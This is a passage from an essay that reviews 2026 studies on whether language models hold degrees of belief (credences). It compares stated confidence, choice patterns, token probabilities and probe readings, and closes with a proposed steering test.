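Smolin and Wilder studied the models' behavior without looking inside them. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the models decided whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age and blood pressure history. In the second, they judged from the transcript of a game of Werewolf whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

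Each model gave 16 responses to every case. Three were estimates of probability: a number, a choice between five ranges, and a choice between labels running from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to recommend screening, and the other 12 presented the same four problems in three different ways. For example, a model might have to:

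- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%;
- accept or decline a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is nine times as bad as testing a healthy patient.

These are equivalent for anyone who only wants the best expected result. At a probability of 10%, the bet's expected gain of 0.1 × 9 equals its expected loss of 0.9 × 1.

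Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpreted *z* as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, or that the player is a werewolf. In the version of their theory that covers the equivalent decisions, the probability of saying yes depends on *z* and on the threshold τ in the instructions:

logit P(yes) = α + β (logit *z* − logit τ)

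The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constants α and β describe how a particular model turns confidence into choices. If α is 0 and β is 3, and the threshold is 10%, we get:

| Degree of belief, *z* | Probability of choosing to screen |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 |

A larger β would make the model switch more sharply from no to yes at the threshold.

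After fitting the constants to one set of cases, they inferred *z* in held-out cases from the three probability estimates and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. They measured success mainly by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions ordered correctly. For highly capable models, the scores were between about 0.8 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adding a second hidden number, or letting the responses depend on *z* in more complicated ways, made almost no difference.

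With constants fitted to two of the three ways of presenting the problem, the theory could also predict the most capable models' answers to the third. Constants fitted to two subject areas likewise worked for the remaining one. For the best models, the single number a model stated as its probability had more than 90% of the predictive success of all its other responses combined.

Weaker models did much worse. They said yes more often as *z* rose, but only loosely, and wording affected them more. They often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models compared on this point, showed almost no such difference. A higher threshold for bets could reflect caution about risk, so it does not prove that a model is irrational. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may also have degrees of belief, but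 ones that don't correspond neatly to probabilities.

### Could the case file explain the agreement?

According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder provide much of the evidence an interpretationist would ask for about the most capable models, at least for simple decisions like these. Behaviourists about credences should also be fairly satisfied, because the models' choices fit together as a set of credences would require. Smolin and Wilder leave open what it takes to have a belief.

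A mentalist can explain the results in another way. Suppose two doctors in different hospitals read the same patient's file. If one estimates a high risk of kidney disease, the other will probably recommend a test, so we could predict the second doctor's decision from the first doctor's estimate even though they share only the file and no mental state. Similarly, a model starts from the same file for each of its 16 responses and reasons about it afresh each time. The hidden number might therefore summarise how serious the patient's condition looks from the file, and need not correspond to any single state that produces all the answers.

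A further experiment partly answers this. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case without committing to a number. They collected five such passages for each of 30 cases in each area, then asked for a probability five times after each passage, which gave 750 answers per model in each area. Typically, about half of the variation between answers to the same case depended on which passage came before. For example, one passage might lead to answers of around 20% and another to answers of around 40%.

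They also took all 16 responses after each of 20 passages per case. Responses that followed the same passage generally predicted one another better than responses that followed different passages, sometimes by a wide margin. The file was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference. Responses that followed different passages still predicted one another to some extent, presumably because the model and the case were the same.

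This suggests that reasoning can change a model's degree of belief, and that the change then affects several kinds of response. It also gives some support to the view that a credence belongs to the conversation rather than to the network. But the mentalist can reply that if a passage says Jamie is avoiding questions, every later answer can draw on that sentence, just as two doctors might both read a colleague's note. Something must happen inside the model when it reads the passage, but we would have to look inside to know whether one state then guides all the answers.

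### When stated confidence and inner signals disagree

Researchers have often failed to find anything inside a language model that matches its stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five fairly small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. They compared the models' stated confidence with the variation in ten sampled answers, and with the predictions of a probe that used the model's activity before answering to predict whether those answers would vary. Across all the tests, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe's predictions was 0.086, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

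Stated confidence was not even consistent across formats. The models could give a number from 0 to 100, choose a label such as "fairly confident", or decide whether to answer or pass. The pairwise correlations between these three measures were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 points, and a pass earned nothing. If *p* is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above 2/3. A model that is 90% confident should therefore answer. Yet when the models had given a number of 90 or more, they passed 27% of the time.

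This counts against taking such reports at face value, but it doesn't show that the probe had found the models' real confidence. The probe predicted whether answers would vary rather than whether they were right. On most of the factual tests, a simple program given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became informative. Questions about obscure people might look difficult from their wording alone.

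Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in a much larger group of 30 models. They compared a model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, with the probability it gave to its chosen option on eight tasks with fixed answer options. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135.

The correlation was weak partly because the scores varied little. Models trained to follow instructions often stated a confidence near the top of the scale and also gave their chosen option a probability near 1. When scores fall in such a narrow range, they can correlate weakly even if they are related. Zhang and colleagues do not treat the token probabilities as the models' true uncertainty, and we have already seen reasons to doubt that such probabilities are credences. The weak correlation therefore doesn't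 rule out that the models have credences which neither stated confidence nor token probabilities measure well.

### Do the numbers obey the laws of probability?

If a model has credences, they should be at least roughly consistent with one another. Matta and colleagues tested this with questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?", whose second step is "Where was David Fincher born?" Someone who gets the full question right by this route must also have the right answer to the second step, so they should not be more confident about the full question. When Matta and colleagues measured a Qwen reasoning model's confidence by sampling answers, it broke this rule on 31% of questions. Stated confidence and token probabilities produced far fewer violations, but mainly because they were nearly always close to certainty.

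Matta and colleagues point out that a violation could mean either that the model's confidence is incoherent or that the sampled answers do not reflect its confidence. The second is a serious possibility because, as we have seen, a rational agent would not vary its answers in proportion to its credences.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, show how much a model's measured probabilities can depend on the method of measurement. They used 160 short texts, each of which fitted exactly one of three labels, and asked whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. When they took the probabilities from the first token of Qwen3.8-27B's answer, the totals differed from 1 by 0.29 on average, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the same model stated its probabilities, the average difference was 0.12,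 and it accepted both statements more often than it rejected both. It is hard to see how both results could be accurate reports of the same credences.

They also tested Jev, a system built to give probabilities rather than text. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation had a sum that differed from 1 by only 0.06, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule for a statement and its negation almost perfectly, so the errors of Qwen3.8-27B may not be typical of the strongest models.

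Probabilities read from a model's internal states are not perfectly coherent either. Dies and colleagues found that at most 0.21% of pairs of statements met their standard of coherence exactly. But the typical change needed to make the probabilities coherent was only 1.5 percentage points for statements about cities and 6.2 for definitions of words. Some of this near-coherence may come from the probes, which were trained on correctly labeled examples. Credences need not be perfectly coherent, so errors of this size are not a strong objection to treating the states as credences.

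### Why the results differ

The main results are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Models | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, including GPT-5.6 Terra | Different responses to the same case | One number predicts most responses of capable models |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Five Qwen2.5 models | Stated confidence and a probe | Correlation of 0.086 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families | Stated confidence and token probabilities | Average correlation of 0.135 |
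| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B and Jev | A statement and its negation | Average error of 0.06 to 0.29 |

Capability explains some of the conflict. Ghosh and colleagues tested models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and Smolin and Wilder also got poor results from small models. But size does not explain all of it, because Zhang and colleagues found that larger models did better only when they had not been trained to follow instructions.

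The tasks also differed. In the studies with low correlations, models had to rate their confidence in their own answers, and they usually rated it very high. Smolin and Wilder asked about patients and players whose circumstances varied widely, so there was more variation for a good measure to detect. They also told the models to reason before answering, whereas Li and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of Qwen3.8-27B.

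The choice of measure may matter most. Suppose a model concludes that a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease. It has been told to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance, so it chooses "Screen this patient" and gives that option a probability of 0.99. Comparing 0.3 with 0.99 would show a large mismatch even though the model acted sensibly on its estimate, because the 0.99 reflects how settled the choice was rather than how likely the disease is. A model could therefore do well on Smolin and Wilder's test and badly on one that relied on token probabilities. This explanation is partly conjecture, because none of these studies compared the hidden number inferred from a model's choices with a signal inside the same model.

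### Is a credence the best explanation?

We accept that electrons exist, though we can't see them, because they best explain what we do see. Keeling and Street considered a similar argument for credences in language models. A model can navigate a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout, and degrees of confidence about where things are might best explain this ability. But the model might instead have learned patterns in language that happen to produce good answers. In 2024, Keeling and Street concluded that it was at least plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence was inconclusive.

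The alternative explanation now looks weaker, at least for the strongest models. If a model had learned one set of verbal habits for bets and another for medical decisions, we would not expect constants from one to predict the other so well. A shared degree of confidence would explain this better. The two explanations can also both be true, since a model may acquire credences by learning patterns in text.

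For an interpretationist, "inconclusive" is therefore too cautious a verdict on the most capable models, though only for the kinds of decision that researchers have tested. For a mentalist, the verdict still seems right, but the case for credences is stronger than it was in 2024. Some inner states carry information about truth and affect what models do, and probes can extract roughly coherent probabilities from model activity. But there is no evidence that a single graded state has all these properties and also produces the pattern in a model's choices.

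Steering could provide that evidence. Suppose a model's responses suggest that it is 15% confident that a patient has kidney disease. It should agree to screen when the threshold for screening is 5% or 10%, and refuse when it is 20% or 33%. If researchers find an inner state that seems to correspond to this confidence, they can raise it to 25%. The model should then state a higher probability and agree to screen at the 20% threshold, but still refuse at 33%. If it starts agreeing to everything, the state they found is not a credence. The state should also rise without steering when researchers add a worrying blood test result to the patient's file.
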